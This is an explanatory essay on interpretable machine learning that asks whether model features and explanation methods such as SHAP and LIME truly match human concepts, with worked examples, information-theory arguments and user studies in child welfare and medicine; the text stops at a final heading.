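# Do the features in interpretable models correspond to human concepts?

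## What does it mean for a feature to match a human concept?

Interpretable machine learning is AI research that aims to make models' predictions understandable to people. Most of its methods describe a prediction in terms of features, the quantities a model works with, and name those features in ordinary or professional language. A typical result is "the model classified this photograph as a zebra because of the stripes".

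People who read that sentence expect a horse painted with stripes to get a higher zebra score, a zebra with its stripes edited out to get a lower one, and a change of background to matter little. But the quantity labeled "stripes" might respond to any high-contrast texture, or to the dry grass where photographers tend to find zebras. Those expectations would then be wrong, even though the sentence would be just as easy to read. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the match between named concepts and a network's features as a critical assumption of these methods that nobody has rigorously validated, mainly for lack of standard measures.

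### Features, activations and labels

A feature is any quantity that a model computes with or that an explanation refers to. People choose or construct designed features before training. For example, a bank building a loan model may include one column for income and another for late payments. Learned features arise from training, either in the model or in a tool that analyses it.

Most learned features of interest are inside neural networks. A network consists of layers of units called neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of incoming numbers and passes it through a simple function. A neuron's value on a given input is its activation. Training sets the weights, and no engineer assigns a role to any neuron, but sometimes a neuron seems to have one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, describes an ideal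 case in which a neuron is strongly active whenever the word "blue" appears, stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things when researchers change its value.

Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, so researchers also look at directions. A layer with 500 units turns every input into a list of 500 activations, which can be pictured as a point in a 500-dimensional space. A direction in that space assigns a fixed weight to each unit, and the weighted sum of the activations measures how strongly an input expresses that direction. For example, if a layer has two units with activations of 2 and 1, the strength along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0.

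Researchers use the word "feature" loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds it applied to neurons, directions, entries in a dictionary of patterns learned by a separate network, and the nodes of a circuit. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out a deeper ambiguity, which is that the word sometimes means a component inside the model and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the component the vehicle and the property the content. "Stripes" can name both the pattern on an animal and a number in the network, and whether the number corresponds to the pattern is an open question. Barez and colleagues reserve "feature" for model representations that correspond to a human-interpretable concept. Under that definition every feature matches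 a concept, so the looser sense is better for asking whether features do.

A label is the word or phrase that someone attaches to a feature to say what it stands for. An attribution is a number for how much a feature contributed to one prediction. Attributions are simplest in a model whose last step adds up weighted features. If "stripes" has an activation of 0.9 and a weight of 2.0 towards "zebra", it contributes 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8 to the zebra score. Changing the label to "dry grass" or "feature 17" would not change the score.

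Labels matter because they are meant to show which property of an input a model responded to, which attributions to raw inputs can leave unclear. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that tags a picture of a red sports car as "positive". A heat map can highlight the responsible pixels, but the viewer still cannot tell whether the classifier responded to the car, its redness or its sportiness.

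### Three standards of correspondence

When someone claims that a feature corresponds to a concept, they may have any of three standards in mind.

The weakest kind of match is readability, which means that the reader understands the label. This varies from person to person. Marconato and colleagues note that "intraepithelial" may be essential to a doctor but meaningless to a patient. Readability also concerns only the label, so a feature can have a readable label that has nothing to do with it.

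A stronger standard requires the feature and the concept to have the same extension, which means that the feature is active in exactly the cases where the concept applies. A "stripes" feature meets this standard if it is active on all striped things and inactive on everything else.

The most demanding standard is that the feature must affect the model's prediction in the way the explanation attributes to the concept. A network could contain a near-perfect stripe detector whose output no later part of the network uses. It would then be false to say that the network made its prediction because of the stripes.

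Other fields have made a similar distinction. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and Kriegeskorte, 2026) reviews what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by a "representation". Some researchers require only that a representation carry information, some that the information be in a usable format, and some that the system actually use it. Much of the disagreement about whether a network "has" a concept seems to be about which of these requirements to apply.

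### Concepts as sets, and how to compare them

There is no agreed definition of "concept". In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, the philosopher Freiesleben (2023) describes what concepts do rather than what they are. He considers a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, so "smartphone" is a human concept today but wasn't a century ago. Barez and colleagues define a concept more broadly, as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have a human description.

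Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, trace the difficulty to an old philosophical disagreement about what a concept is. On the Platonic view, a concept is an abstract entity that exists independently of its instances. On the view they call class-nominalist, a concept is the set of its instances, so "striped" is the set of all striped things. They adopt the set view, largely because researchers already name a feature by looking at the examples that activate it most.

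The set view is practical because it lets researchers measure a match by counting examples, but it can't distinguish two concepts that have the same members. Freiesleben imagines a researcher who collects pictures to find the direction for "basketball", in a dataset where basketballs happen to be the only orange objects. "Basketball" and "orange" have the same members in that dataset, so the researcher may well have found the direction for orange. Someone who thinks of concepts as abstract entities can say that these are two concepts, but has nothing to count. A sensible middle course is to treat a concept as a category or property that people use and can apply to new cases, and to compare extensions on examples varied enough to distinguish the rival concepts, which here would take only one picture of a pumpkin.

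Suppose four of ten images are striped, and a feature labelled "stripes" is active on five of the ten, three of which are striped.

| | Striped | Not striped |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 3 | 2 |
| Feature inactive | 1 | 4 |

Precision is the share of images activating the feature that are striped, which is 3 out of 5, or 0.60. Recall is the share of striped images that activate the feature, which is 3 out of 4, or 0.75. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.67. A related measure, intersection over union, divides the number of images that are striped and activate the feature by the number that meet at least one of those conditions, which gives 3 out of 6, or 0.50. For comparison, a useless feature that was active on all ten images would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.57, so an F1 of 0.67 is only a modest improvement.

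Precision and recall, which F1 combines, can each mislead when used alone. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active only on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If someone labels the neuron "animal", precision is perfect, because every picture that activates it shows an animal. But recall is 0.50, because only half the animals activate it, which shows that the label is too broad. The label "dog" has perfect recall but a precision of 0.67. Of the three labels, only "pet" scores 1 on both. (The paper swaps the two names, because it treats the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity rather than the reverse.) A very common test, showing people the images that activate a neuron most strongly and asking whether the label fits, measures precision but ignores recall.

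Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a feature *F* and a concept *C*, it is the sum, over all combinations of their values, of *p*(*f*, *c*) × log₂[*p*(*f*, *c*) ÷ (*p*(*f*) *p*(*c*))], measured in bits. It is zero when the two are independent. In the ten-image example, it is about 0.12 bits, while the uncertainty about whether an image is striped is 0.97 bits, so the feature removes roughly an eighth of that uncertainty. Mutual information does not distinguish a feature that signals a concept's presence from one that signals its absence, so a feature active on exactly the six images without stripes would carry all 0.97 bits but have an F1 of zero. Mutual information is therefore useful for detecting information that a feature should not contain, but not for checking whether the feature's label is right.

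### Playing the concept's role

Freiesleben combines extension and role in a single test. Concepts, he argues, have an abstractional role, since they apply to some objects and not others, and a functional role, since someone who has learned a concept can do things with it. A part of a model represents a learned concept if it meets two conditions:

- **Coactivation:** the part is active when the model receives instances of the concept.
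- **Functional role:** removing or manipulating the part removes or changes the role that the concept plays in the prediction.

In Freiesleben's example, part of a network represents addition if it is active each time the network adds, and if removing it leaves the network unable to solve ordinary addition problems. Similarly, a "stripes" feature would have to be active on striped images, and suppressing it would have to remove the contribution of stripes to the zebra score. Both conditions can be met to varying degrees, and Freiesleben regards perfect representation as the exception.

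Barez and colleagues require much the same in their definition of a feature: its activation must both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) applies Freiesleben's conditions to features extracted from language models. Researchers often assume, without saying so, that these features match human concepts.

Freiesleben used the test to assess the popular belief that networks store human concepts in individual units, and concluded that the evidence for it is very weak. Much of his case is about network dissection, a method that compares the image regions where a unit is most active with regions that people have marked as showing a concept. Even the best examples displayed by the method's inventors had an intersection over union of at most 30%, and they counted a unit as a match from 4% upwards. In one network, up to 37 different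 units matched "airplane". A follow-up study tested the units' functional role by removing them, and found little effect on overall performance. Performance on the affected class fell by around 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case.

The coactivation figures are hard to dispute, but the removal figures are more ambiguous. If 37 units all help detect airplanes, removing any one of them should do little, because the other 36 remain. Freiesleben expects that removing all 37 would also make only a minor difference, but he extrapolates this from the single-unit results rather than measuring it. The group might pass the removal test even though each unit fails it. His conclusion about individual units survives this objection, since a concept spread over many units is not stored in any one of them, but it does not extend to directions and other combinations of units. He thinks networks probably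 learn some human concepts, alongside others that people do not use.

### Transferring names from person to machine

None of the definitions so far requires a particular person. Marconato and colleagues think this is a mistake, and they include a human observer in their definition. In their model, underlying factors in the world produce an image. The machine turns the image into its own features, and the observer turns the same image into their own concepts, which have names. These concepts need not be the factors that produced the image. For example, biological processes make an apple look ripe, but most people need only the concept "red". Communication depends on whether the observer can apply the name of their own concept to a machine feature without changing the name's meaning.

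They picture this as a game in which the observer has one knob for each of their concepts and can watch the machine's features while turning the knobs. If turning the "stripes" knob moves one feature in an intelligible way, the observer can call that feature "stripes". A representation that supports this game has what they call alignment. In the simplest case, where each knob turns independently of the others, alignment has two requirements. Each machine feature must depend on only one human concept, so that turning any other knob leaves it unchanged. The dependence must also be monotonic, meaning that as the concept increases, the feature on average only rises or only falls. In symbols, *Z*ⱼ = *μ*ⱼ(*H*₍π₍ⱼ₎₎, *N*ⱼ), where *Z*ⱼ is the machine feature, *H*₍π₍ⱼ₎₎ the one concept matched to it, *N*ⱼ random noise and *μ*ⱼ the monotonic relation.

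A "stripes" feature that also rises when the observer adds dry grass violates the requirement of a single concept. It could still have an excellent F1 score on ordinary photographs, where zebras and grass appear together, but the observer can detect the problem by varying stripes and grass separately. A feature that depends on stripes alone violates monotonicity if it rises for faint stripes, falls for moderate ones and rises again for bold ones. Such a feature is "disentangled", a property that researchers have often linked to interpretability, but the observer cannot anticipate what it will do, so alignment is strictly stronger than disentanglement.

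Real concepts often depend on one another. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so a person would not call a feature "temperature" if changing it had no matching effect on the feature for colour. Marconato and colleagues extend the definition to such cases, and to groups of features that jointly encode a group of concepts, such as the coordinates of an object. There they replace monotonicity with the condition that a person can follow the transformation in their head. Which transformations qualify depends on the person's knowledge and cognitive limits. Marconato and colleagues accept that only user studies can settle this, which seems right for a definition that starts from an observer.

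Alignment does not guarantee understanding, since a reader may be inattentive or overloaded. It also doesn't have to be perfect, because people communicate well enough with slightly different meanings, and only the concepts that appear in an explanation need to match.

In Marconato and colleagues' account, the observer uses the knobs to change stripes in the world and watches the feature, whereas Freiesleben's experimenter changes the feature and watches the prediction. Marconato and colleagues deliberately distinguish alignment, which relates an explanation's features to human concepts, from faithfulness, which relates those features to what happens inside the model. An explanation can have either without the other. Saying that a model called an animal a zebra "because of the stripes" requires both, since a feature can match the concept of stripes without having contributed to the prediction.

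## Can an explanation add meaning that the features lack?

Most explanation methods calculate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. A simple argument suggests that these methods cannot help determine whether the features match human concepts.

An explanation of a prediction pairs numbers with feature names, as in "late payments: −1.8". The method computes the number from the model and the input, but the name comes from another source, such as a column heading or a researcher who labelled the feature. If the name is meaningless to the reader or describes the feature wrongly, the number does not fix the problem. "Feature 17: −1.8" may be a correct statement about a loan model, but an applicant cannot learn from it why the bank refused the loan.

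Researchers have made this argument repeatedly. Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2018), in *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations*, wrote that explanations are as good as the features they use. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, concluded from projects with social workers, doctors and security analysts that models are "only as interpretable as their features". *xMICD* (2026), a paper on representing patients' diagnosis codes, applies the point even to linear regression, one of the simplest models in use.

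### Where explanation methods assume meaningful features

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls this requirement decomposability. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might represent all patients with blood pressure above some level, and a weight in a linear model might represent the strength of the association between a feature and the outcome. Because every input must be interpretable by itself, decomposability excludes models with "highly engineered or anonymous features", however simple the rest of the model is.

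Linear models can lose the advantage in interpretability that they are commonly thought to have over deep neural networks. A deep network usually works on raw or lightly processed data, so its inputs have plain meanings. To reach similar accuracy, a linear model often needs features that engineers have constructed from the same data in many steps. Lipton cites a case in which linear models could approach the accuracy of recurrent networks, which process data in sequence, only by giving up decomposability. The recurrent network's internal parameters have no intuitive explanation either, so the comparison does not show that deep networks are easy to understand.

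Weights can mislead even when the inputs are meaningful. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, tried to give neural networks the readability of linear models. Their self-explaining network computes

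*f*(*x*) = Σᵢ *θ*ᵢ(*x*) *h*ᵢ(*x*),

where *h*ᵢ(*x*) is a score for how strongly concept *i* is present in the input *x*, and *θ*ᵢ(*x*) is the weight of that concept. Unlike the weights of an ordinary linear model, these can differ from one input to the next. The explanation of a prediction is the list of concept scores and weights. A penalty during training keeps the weights similar for similar inputs, so that the network behaves like a linear model in the neighbourhood of each input. The definition also requires the number of concepts to be small. A further condition states simply that *h*ᵢ(*x*) is an interpretable representation of *x*.

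That condition has no formula. Ideally experts would supply the concepts. Otherwise the network learns them, with training that pushes it to preserve the information in the input and to use few concepts at a time, and a person interprets each concept by looking at the training examples that activate it most. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call this last step grounding and acknowledge that it is more subjective than the others. In a network trained on handwritten digits, their third concept seemed to represent diagonal strokes, which are common in 7s. But the examples that activate a concept most don't show what it misses, so this one might still miss most of the diagonal strokes in the data. The training penalty constrains the weight on the concept, but the concept's meaning still depends on a viewer's impression.

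Other methods explain a trained model from outside. LIME, one of the best known, makes many small changes to an input, records the model's predictions and fits a simple linear model to them. A weight on a single pixel would mean little, so LIME first translates the input into an "interpretable representation", usually a list of ones and zeros that records which understandable parts are present. These parts are words in a sentence, patches of neighbouring pixels in a photograph, and ranges such as age groups in a table.

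Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, call these representations the backbone of many explanation methods and note that they define the question an explanation answers. Yet researchers tend to take the representation as given or use a default. The defaults split a photograph along visible edges and divide a numerical column into ranges that each hold an equal share of the cases. A patch of the photograph might then cover half an ear and some snow, a combination that has no name.

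Even the absence of a feature has to be defined. Most vision models cannot process a picture with holes in it, so the software paints over a patch instead of removing it. Sokol and Flach used a photograph that a model classified as an Eskimo dog with 83% probability. Painting all but one of the patches in their own average colours lowered the probability only to 77%, while painting them black lowered it to 9%. The same patches can therefore seem almost irrelevant or essential, depending on which colour represents absence.

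### One model, two explanations

A simple model shows how much an explanation depends on the choice of features. Suppose a bank scores applicants with *y* = 3*a* + *b*, where *a* is income and *b* is savings, each rescaled to average 0. An applicant with *a* = 1 and *b* = −1 scores 2, with attributions of 3 for income and −1 for savings.

The bank could describe the same applicant with two other features:

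*u* = (*a* + *b*)/√2 and *v* = (*a* − *b*)/√2.

Geometrically, this turns the axes by 45 degrees and flips one of them. It loses no information, because *a* = (*u* + *v*)/√2 and *b* = (*u* − *v*)/√2. Substituting these into the model gives

*y* = 3(*u* + *v*)/√2 + (*u* − *v*)/√2 = 2√2 *u* + √2 *v*.

| Features | Applicant's values | Weights | Attributions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | 1, −1 | 3, 1 | 3, −1 | 2 |
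| *u*, *v* | 0, √2 | 2√2, √2 | 0, 2 | 2 |

Every applicant gets the same score as before, but the explanation has changed. Low savings counted against this applicant in the original features, but nothing did in the new ones. The combined level of income and savings contributed 0, and the excess of income over savings contributed 2. Both sets of attributions are correct, and the model's predictions give no basis for choosing between them because they are the same in both cases. The content of the explanation therefore depended on the choice of features.

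Knowing which concepts the reader uses can determine which pair of features to prefer. Marconato and colleagues note that features stay aligned, in their sense, when they are reordered or rescaled, because each feature still depends on a single concept. Rotating the axes breaks this alignment, because a change in income alone then changes both *u* and *v*. A reader who thinks in terms of income and savings can apply those names only to *a* and *b*.

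Ordinary data preparation can also change an explanation. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied SHAP, a popular attribution method. SHAP measures how much learning a feature's value changes the expected prediction, averaged over all the orders in which the features' values could be learned. They applied it to a model that uses US survey data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. For one person, age was the most important feature, with a weight of 0.99. They then grouped ages into 12 equal ranges and replaced each age with the median of its range, without changing the model or SHAP. The weight of age fell to 0.37, and age became the fifth most important feature. On a second dataset, about public health insurance, merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero.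 Hwang and colleagues warn that a company could use such choices to hide discrimination from an auditor.

Unlike turning the axes, though, grouping ages discards information. Patel (2026) shows in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that, for a common version of SHAP, grouping ages before they reach a fixed model is exactly equivalent to changing the ages of both the person and the reference group in the same way, then explaining the model's prediction. Some of the change in the attributions therefore reflects a real change in the input.

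Patel also measured the size of the effect, using a fixed model of income, 120 people and six ways of grouping ages. Depending on the grouping, 45% to 94% of people had a large change in the SHAP attribution for age while their predicted class stayed the same. A change counted as large if it was bigger than 95% of the changes that came from rerunning SHAP. The ranking of the features barely changed, and LIME's attribution for age changed by more than its own random variation in only two of the six cases. But when Hwang and colleagues retrained the model on grouped ages, they found that age moved by up to 20 places in the ranking. There is therefore good evidence that encoding affects the size of SHAP attributions, but its effect on rankings seems to vary a lot with the data and the model.

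### What computation can add

These examples show that explanations depend on their features, which is weaker than saying that an explanation cannot add meaning. The best support for the stronger claim is a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let *C* be a concept, *Z* a set of features and *E* an explanation computed from *Z* alone. Then

*I*(*C*; *E*) ≤ *I*(*C*; *Z*),

where *I* is mutual information. To prove it, split the information that *Z* and *E* jointly carry about *C* in two ways:

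*I*(*C*; *Z*) + *I*(*C*; *E* | *Z*) = *I*(*C*; *E*) + *I*(*C*; *Z* | *E*).

The term *I*(*C*; *E* | *Z*) is what the explanation adds for someone who already knows the features. It is zero because that person could compute the explanation themselves. The last term, *I*(*C*; *Z* | *E*), cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, draws the practical lesson that processing can make data easier to use but is no substitute for enough relevant data.

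The "stripes" feature in the earlier ten-image example carried roughly 0.12 bits of information about its concept, so no chart, attribution or sentence computed from that feature alone can carry more.

But features can contain information about a concept without being meaningful to a person. The pixels of a photograph, for example, contain all of its information about stripes, yet a list of a million pixel values explains nothing to a person. The inequality doesn't rule out an explanation that makes such features more meaningful.

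For example, let *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ be independent fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and let *C* = *Z*₁ XOR *Z*₂, which is 1 when the flips differ and 0 when they match. *C* equals *Z*₂ if *Z*₁ is 0 and the opposite of *Z*₂ if *Z*₁ is 1, so in either case *C* is 1 half the time. Knowing *Z*₁ alone therefore gives no information about *C*, and the same is true of *Z*₂, so *I*(*C*; *Z*₁) = *I*(*C*; *Z*₂) = 0. Together the two flips determine *C*, so *I*(*C*; *Z*₁, *Z*₂) = 1 bit.

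A staircase light with a switch on each floor can be wired to come on whenever the switches are in different positions. Someone who examined each switch's position separately would conclude that neither switch had anything to do with the light. If the two positions are the features, the explanation "the switches are in different positions" has a meaning that neither feature has by itself.

A list of attributions would not show this. A model that outputs *C* has an average output of 0.5. When exactly one switch is up, the output is 1, and SHAP divides the 0.5 difference from the average equally, giving each switch 0.25. These values are the same whichever switch is up, and they don't show that the model is comparing positions.

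*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point precise by measuring information relative to an observer with limited computing power. The measure is roughly how much better that observer can predict *C* with the features than without them. An observer who can only add up weighted features gains nothing from the two switches, because no weighted sum of their positions predicts *C* better than a constant guess of one half. If someone adds *Z*₁ XOR *Z*₂ as a third feature, the same observer gains the full bit. Computation can therefore increase usable information, although the data processing inequality rules this out for ordinary information. People also have limited computing power, so an explanation that does some of the computing for them can help.

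Explanations can also draw on information outside the features. Zytek and colleagues recommend undoing the transformations that prepared the data for the model, so that a rescaled income of 1.0 appears as a sum of money again. They also recommend tracing features back to the original records, such as the network logs behind a security warning. Converting the income back requires the average and spread of the original incomes, and the logs contain details that the features leave out. Neither practice conflicts with the inequality, because it covers only explanations that use the features alone.

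So the claim that models are only as interpretable as their features is too strong if it refers to features taken one at a time. A method that takes the features and their names as given, and only computes numbers for them, still cannot make them meaningful. Combining features, going back to the data or writing better descriptions can make them meaningful, but then somebody has to establish that the new description is correct.

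*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) includes this requirement in its definition of interpretability. A model is interpretable to a user if the model's variables can be translated into the user's, and the user's into the model's, so that their conclusions match. The choice of words is a matter of convention, so "unum" would work as well as "one", but the translation is not. Checking it completely would require covering every possible input, which is infeasible.

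### Three forms of garbage in, garbage out

Programmers say "garbage in, garbage out" when a correct procedure produces nonsense because its input was bad. In an explanation, the bad input can be a feature with no meaning, a feature that measures something other than what it is named for, or a feature whose learned behaviour no longer matches its label.

A meaningless feature might be an anonymous column or an arbitrary mixture of age and income. Readers can usually tell that something is missing, because the feature has no sensible name, but the usual measures of quality may not detect the problem. Al-Shedivat and colleagues used LIME to explain networks that classified handwritten digits and film reviews, and added random noise to the features used in the explanations. LIME still reproduced the networks' decisions almost perfectly, even when the features were very noisy. They then tested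 a kind of network that has to make its predictions through its own explanations, and it performed worse as the noise increased. Making predictions depend on the explanation's features can therefore expose features that lack information, but it would not help with informative features that have no meaning, since the bank's model is equally accurate in *u* and *v*.

A misnamed feature is harder to notice because the explanation reads well. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) cites the computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 critique of "wishful mnemonics", such as calling part of a program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott thought that programmers who did this mainly misled themselves. The essay finds the same habit in benchmarks named after general abilities they do not measure, such as reading comprehension. Lipton mentions a similar problem in university admissions, where decisions credited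 to "leadership" or "originality" have often disguised racial or gender discrimination. If a model used admissions officers' ratings in a column called "leadership", accurately attributing its decisions to that column would help to hide the problem. Analyzing the model cannot replace checking how the feature was measured.

With drift, people define the concept properly and label the training examples correctly, but the model learns something else. Suppose engineers train a network to score how striped an animal is and then to recognise zebras from that score. The score may come to reflect dry grass as well, because grass helps to predict zebras. Researchers call this extra information leakage. Checking the concept's name and training labels would not reveal this problem, so someone has to test the score on cases that separate stripes from grass.

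### Rankings that leave meaning out

Some accounts of interpretability rank models without considering what their features mean. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) ranks them by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about a prediction. One such question is whether changing at most *k* inputs could reverse the prediction. For decision trees and simple linear classifiers, the time needed to answer it grows polynomially with the size of the problem. For neural networks the question is NP-complete, which most computer scientists take to mean that no efficient general method exists. On this question, trees and linear classifiers are therefore more interpretable than neural networks, as folk wisdom suggests. Whether trees rank above linear classifiers depends on the question.

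The inputs in these proofs are strings of zeros and ones, so renaming "income" as "feature 17" would not affect any result. Barceló and colleagues accept that their notion of interpretability is not definitive, and that most other definitions refer to people.

In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) extend this approach to models that add up a separate function of each input, which many researchers consider interpretable by design. They find that the difficulty of explaining such a model can depend on the type of function and on the values the inputs can take. For example, when the functions are neural networks, finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a prediction is tractable if each input has a short fixed list of possible values but intractable if the inputs are continuous, regardless of what the values stand for.

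*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked 16 methods on 216 datasets and assigned each method a main kind of interpretability. It counts linear regression, for example, as decomposable. This leaves a similar gap, because decomposability on Lipton's definition depends on the inputs. Linear regression can be decomposable on a table of blood pressures but not on a table of anonymous columns.

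Within a family of models, Billa and colleagues use size as a stand-in for interpretability, counting the non-zero weights of linear models and the nodes of trees. But a model can get smaller without becoming easier to interpret. If the bank defines a single feature *p* = (3*a* + *b*)/√10, its model becomes *y* = √10 *p*, with one non-zero weight instead of two. The feature *p* is only the score in different units, so "the score was 2 because of *p*" explains nothing. Billa and colleagues state that they did not try to measure interpretability itself, because there is no accepted objective measure. Their results on accuracy and training time do not depend on such a measure.

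Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) base their theory in *The Standard Interpretable Model* on three premises. The first is that each concept must have the same meaning in the model as it has for the user. The others are that the concepts must determine the prediction, and that the user must be able to follow how the model combines them. The authors argue that a "size" score of 1.3 for one apple means nothing by itself. As in the knob game of Marconato and colleagues, its meaning depends on whether enlarging the apple raises the score.

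## Are features designed by people meaningful to the people who use them?

Designed features can still confuse the people who use them, even though a person chose and named each one. Zytek and colleagues built prediction tools for professionals in five fields, and confusion about the features was a major obstacle in all of them. The professionals knew their own subjects well, but none had a background in machine learning.

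### A risk score for child welfare

Screeners at child-protection agencies in the United States decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a year of work with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a model to help with these decisions. The model is a linear regression with 461 hand-made features, such as the child's age, earlier referrals and past court involvement. It estimates the chance that the child will be removed from home within two years and converts this into a score from 1 to 20. The researchers' tool showed screeners the SHAP attribution of each feature, with red bars for features that raised the score and blue bars for those that lowered it.

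This model is linear and its features are in plain English, so it is very interpretable by the usual standards. Yet Zytek and colleagues report that most of the confusion and distrust came from the features, not from the model or the type of explanation. Some features had awkward wording, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Some overlapped, such as the child's age, which appeared both as a number and as a true-or-false column for each age band. A band could therefore contribute a lot while age itself contributed nothing. Other features, such as whether the family received food aid, seemed irrelevant to the screeners. One screener noticed that two parents' missing dates of birth appeared to lower the risk, "which I can't imagine is protective".

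Better wording would not have resolved this last complaint, because the screener knew what a missing date of birth was but saw no reason why a gap in the records should make a child safer. One possible reason is that an agency holds fewer details about families it has rarely dealt with, but the screener could not tell from a list of attributions whether that was the explanation.

The claim that features caused most of the confusion is the researchers' judgement rather than a count. In the formal test, 13 screeners completed 73 case analyses, and the researchers classified 12 of their comments as reasons for low trust. Only two of these were about confusing information, three said the model had ignored a key fact, and three disagreed with the score. To protect privacy, the test also combined real case descriptions with synthetic feature values, which may have caused some of the discrepancies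 that screeners noticed. In earlier interviews, one team said it did not know enough about what the score itself meant. The study is good evidence that plain-English features can confuse experts, but it does not show how much of the confusion they cause.

### Raw data or summaries

Other professionals wanted something closer to the original data. In *VBridge*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with six clinicians at a Chinese children's hospital on predicting complications after heart surgery. Their model summarised each vital sign with features such as its standard deviation and its "trend", the slope of a line fitted to the readings. Clinicians do not normally judge a patient by the slope of their pulse, so they had little sense of what a high value meant. All six wanted reference values for such features and a way to see the patient records behind them. One said that finding those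 records by hand would take 10 to 20 minutes.

The security analysts in Zytek and colleagues' projects were looking for malware that contacts its controller through large numbers of computer-generated web domains. The model's features included the number of failed domain lookups and the randomness of the domain names. The analysts found the underlying network logs more useful, because they had to investigate the specific domains a machine had tried to reach. They may well have understood "number of failed lookups", but they couldn't use it to decide what to do next.

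Summarising data made it less meaningful to the clinicians but more meaningful to education researchers. Zewe (2022), in *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models*, reports that the researchers preferred a combined feature called "participation" to separate ones such as the number of forum posts. A likely reason is that "participation" was already part of their vocabulary, whereas the slope of a pulse was not part of the clinicians'. But readers may assume they know what a familiar word covers without checking the formula.

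### What makes a feature interpretable

To find out what other researchers meant by "interpretable features", Zytek and colleagues searched 19 leading journals and conferences from 2015 onwards. They found 106 papers on machine learning that used the phrase or an equivalent. Of these, 47 did not elaborate on it, and only 30 offered any definition or measure. Seven of the 30 defined interpretable features as those that people select or engineer, or similar ones. Every feature in the child-welfare model would satisfy that definition. Only one paper measured the interpretability of features with users, by giving 35 people the definition and formula of each feature and asking them to calculate its value on new data.

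Zytek and colleagues proposed a list of more specific properties, which they illustrate with an imaginary model that predicts a car's top speed.

| Property | What it requires | Example that has it | Example that lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Words or codes that the user knows | "Colour is blue: true" | "x12" |
| Human-worded | The user's natural way of putting it | "Colour: blue" | "Colour is blue: true" |
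| Understandable | A real-world quantity that the user can reason about | Horsepower | Normalised horsepower |
| Meaningful | A reason to believe that it is related to the outcome | Horsepower | Colour |
| Abstract concept | A combination of measurements that forms an idea used in the field | Quality | Horsepower |
| Trackable | A clear link to the raw data | "Yearly miles travelled" | Quality |
| Simulatable | Enough information to recompute it | "Total miles travelled per year" | "Yearly miles travelled" |

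A feature can have some of these properties without the others. Normalised horsepower is clearly relevant to speed, but few people could say whether a value of 0.7 is high. Colour is easy to understand, but there is no obvious reason it should affect speed. "Yearly miles travelled" comes from known data, but it might be a total, an average or a trend. The undescribed feature "x12" is not even readable, although it may predict speed well.

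"Meaningful" is used narrowly here and depends on what users have reason to believe. The screener's missing dates of birth were readable and understandable but not meaningful. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that people judge understandability and meaningfulness separately. In the study, 1,440 people each rated three of nine features from medicine, lending and hiring. Ratings of statements such as "I know what this feature measures" formed one cluster, and ratings of the feature's relation to the outcome formed another. The two clusters were correlated, at 0.53 for numerical features and 0.66 for categorical ones, but a model with only one cluster fitted the answers much worse.

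These ratings measure how well people think they understand a feature, which may differ from how well they actually understand it. The second cluster also includes whether it is fair to use the feature, so it mixes understanding with approval. For example, someone may understand why a bank uses postcodes and still think the practice is unfair.

None of the seven properties requires a feature to match the concept it is named after. In the car example, "quality" has the first five, but its formula may not measure quality. Trackability and simulatability come closest to requiring a match, because they let a user check the data and the calculation. The taxonomy therefore mostly concerns whether a reader can understand a feature and finds it relevant, and is less useful for deciding whether the feature and the concept cover the same cases.

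### Asthma and pneumonia

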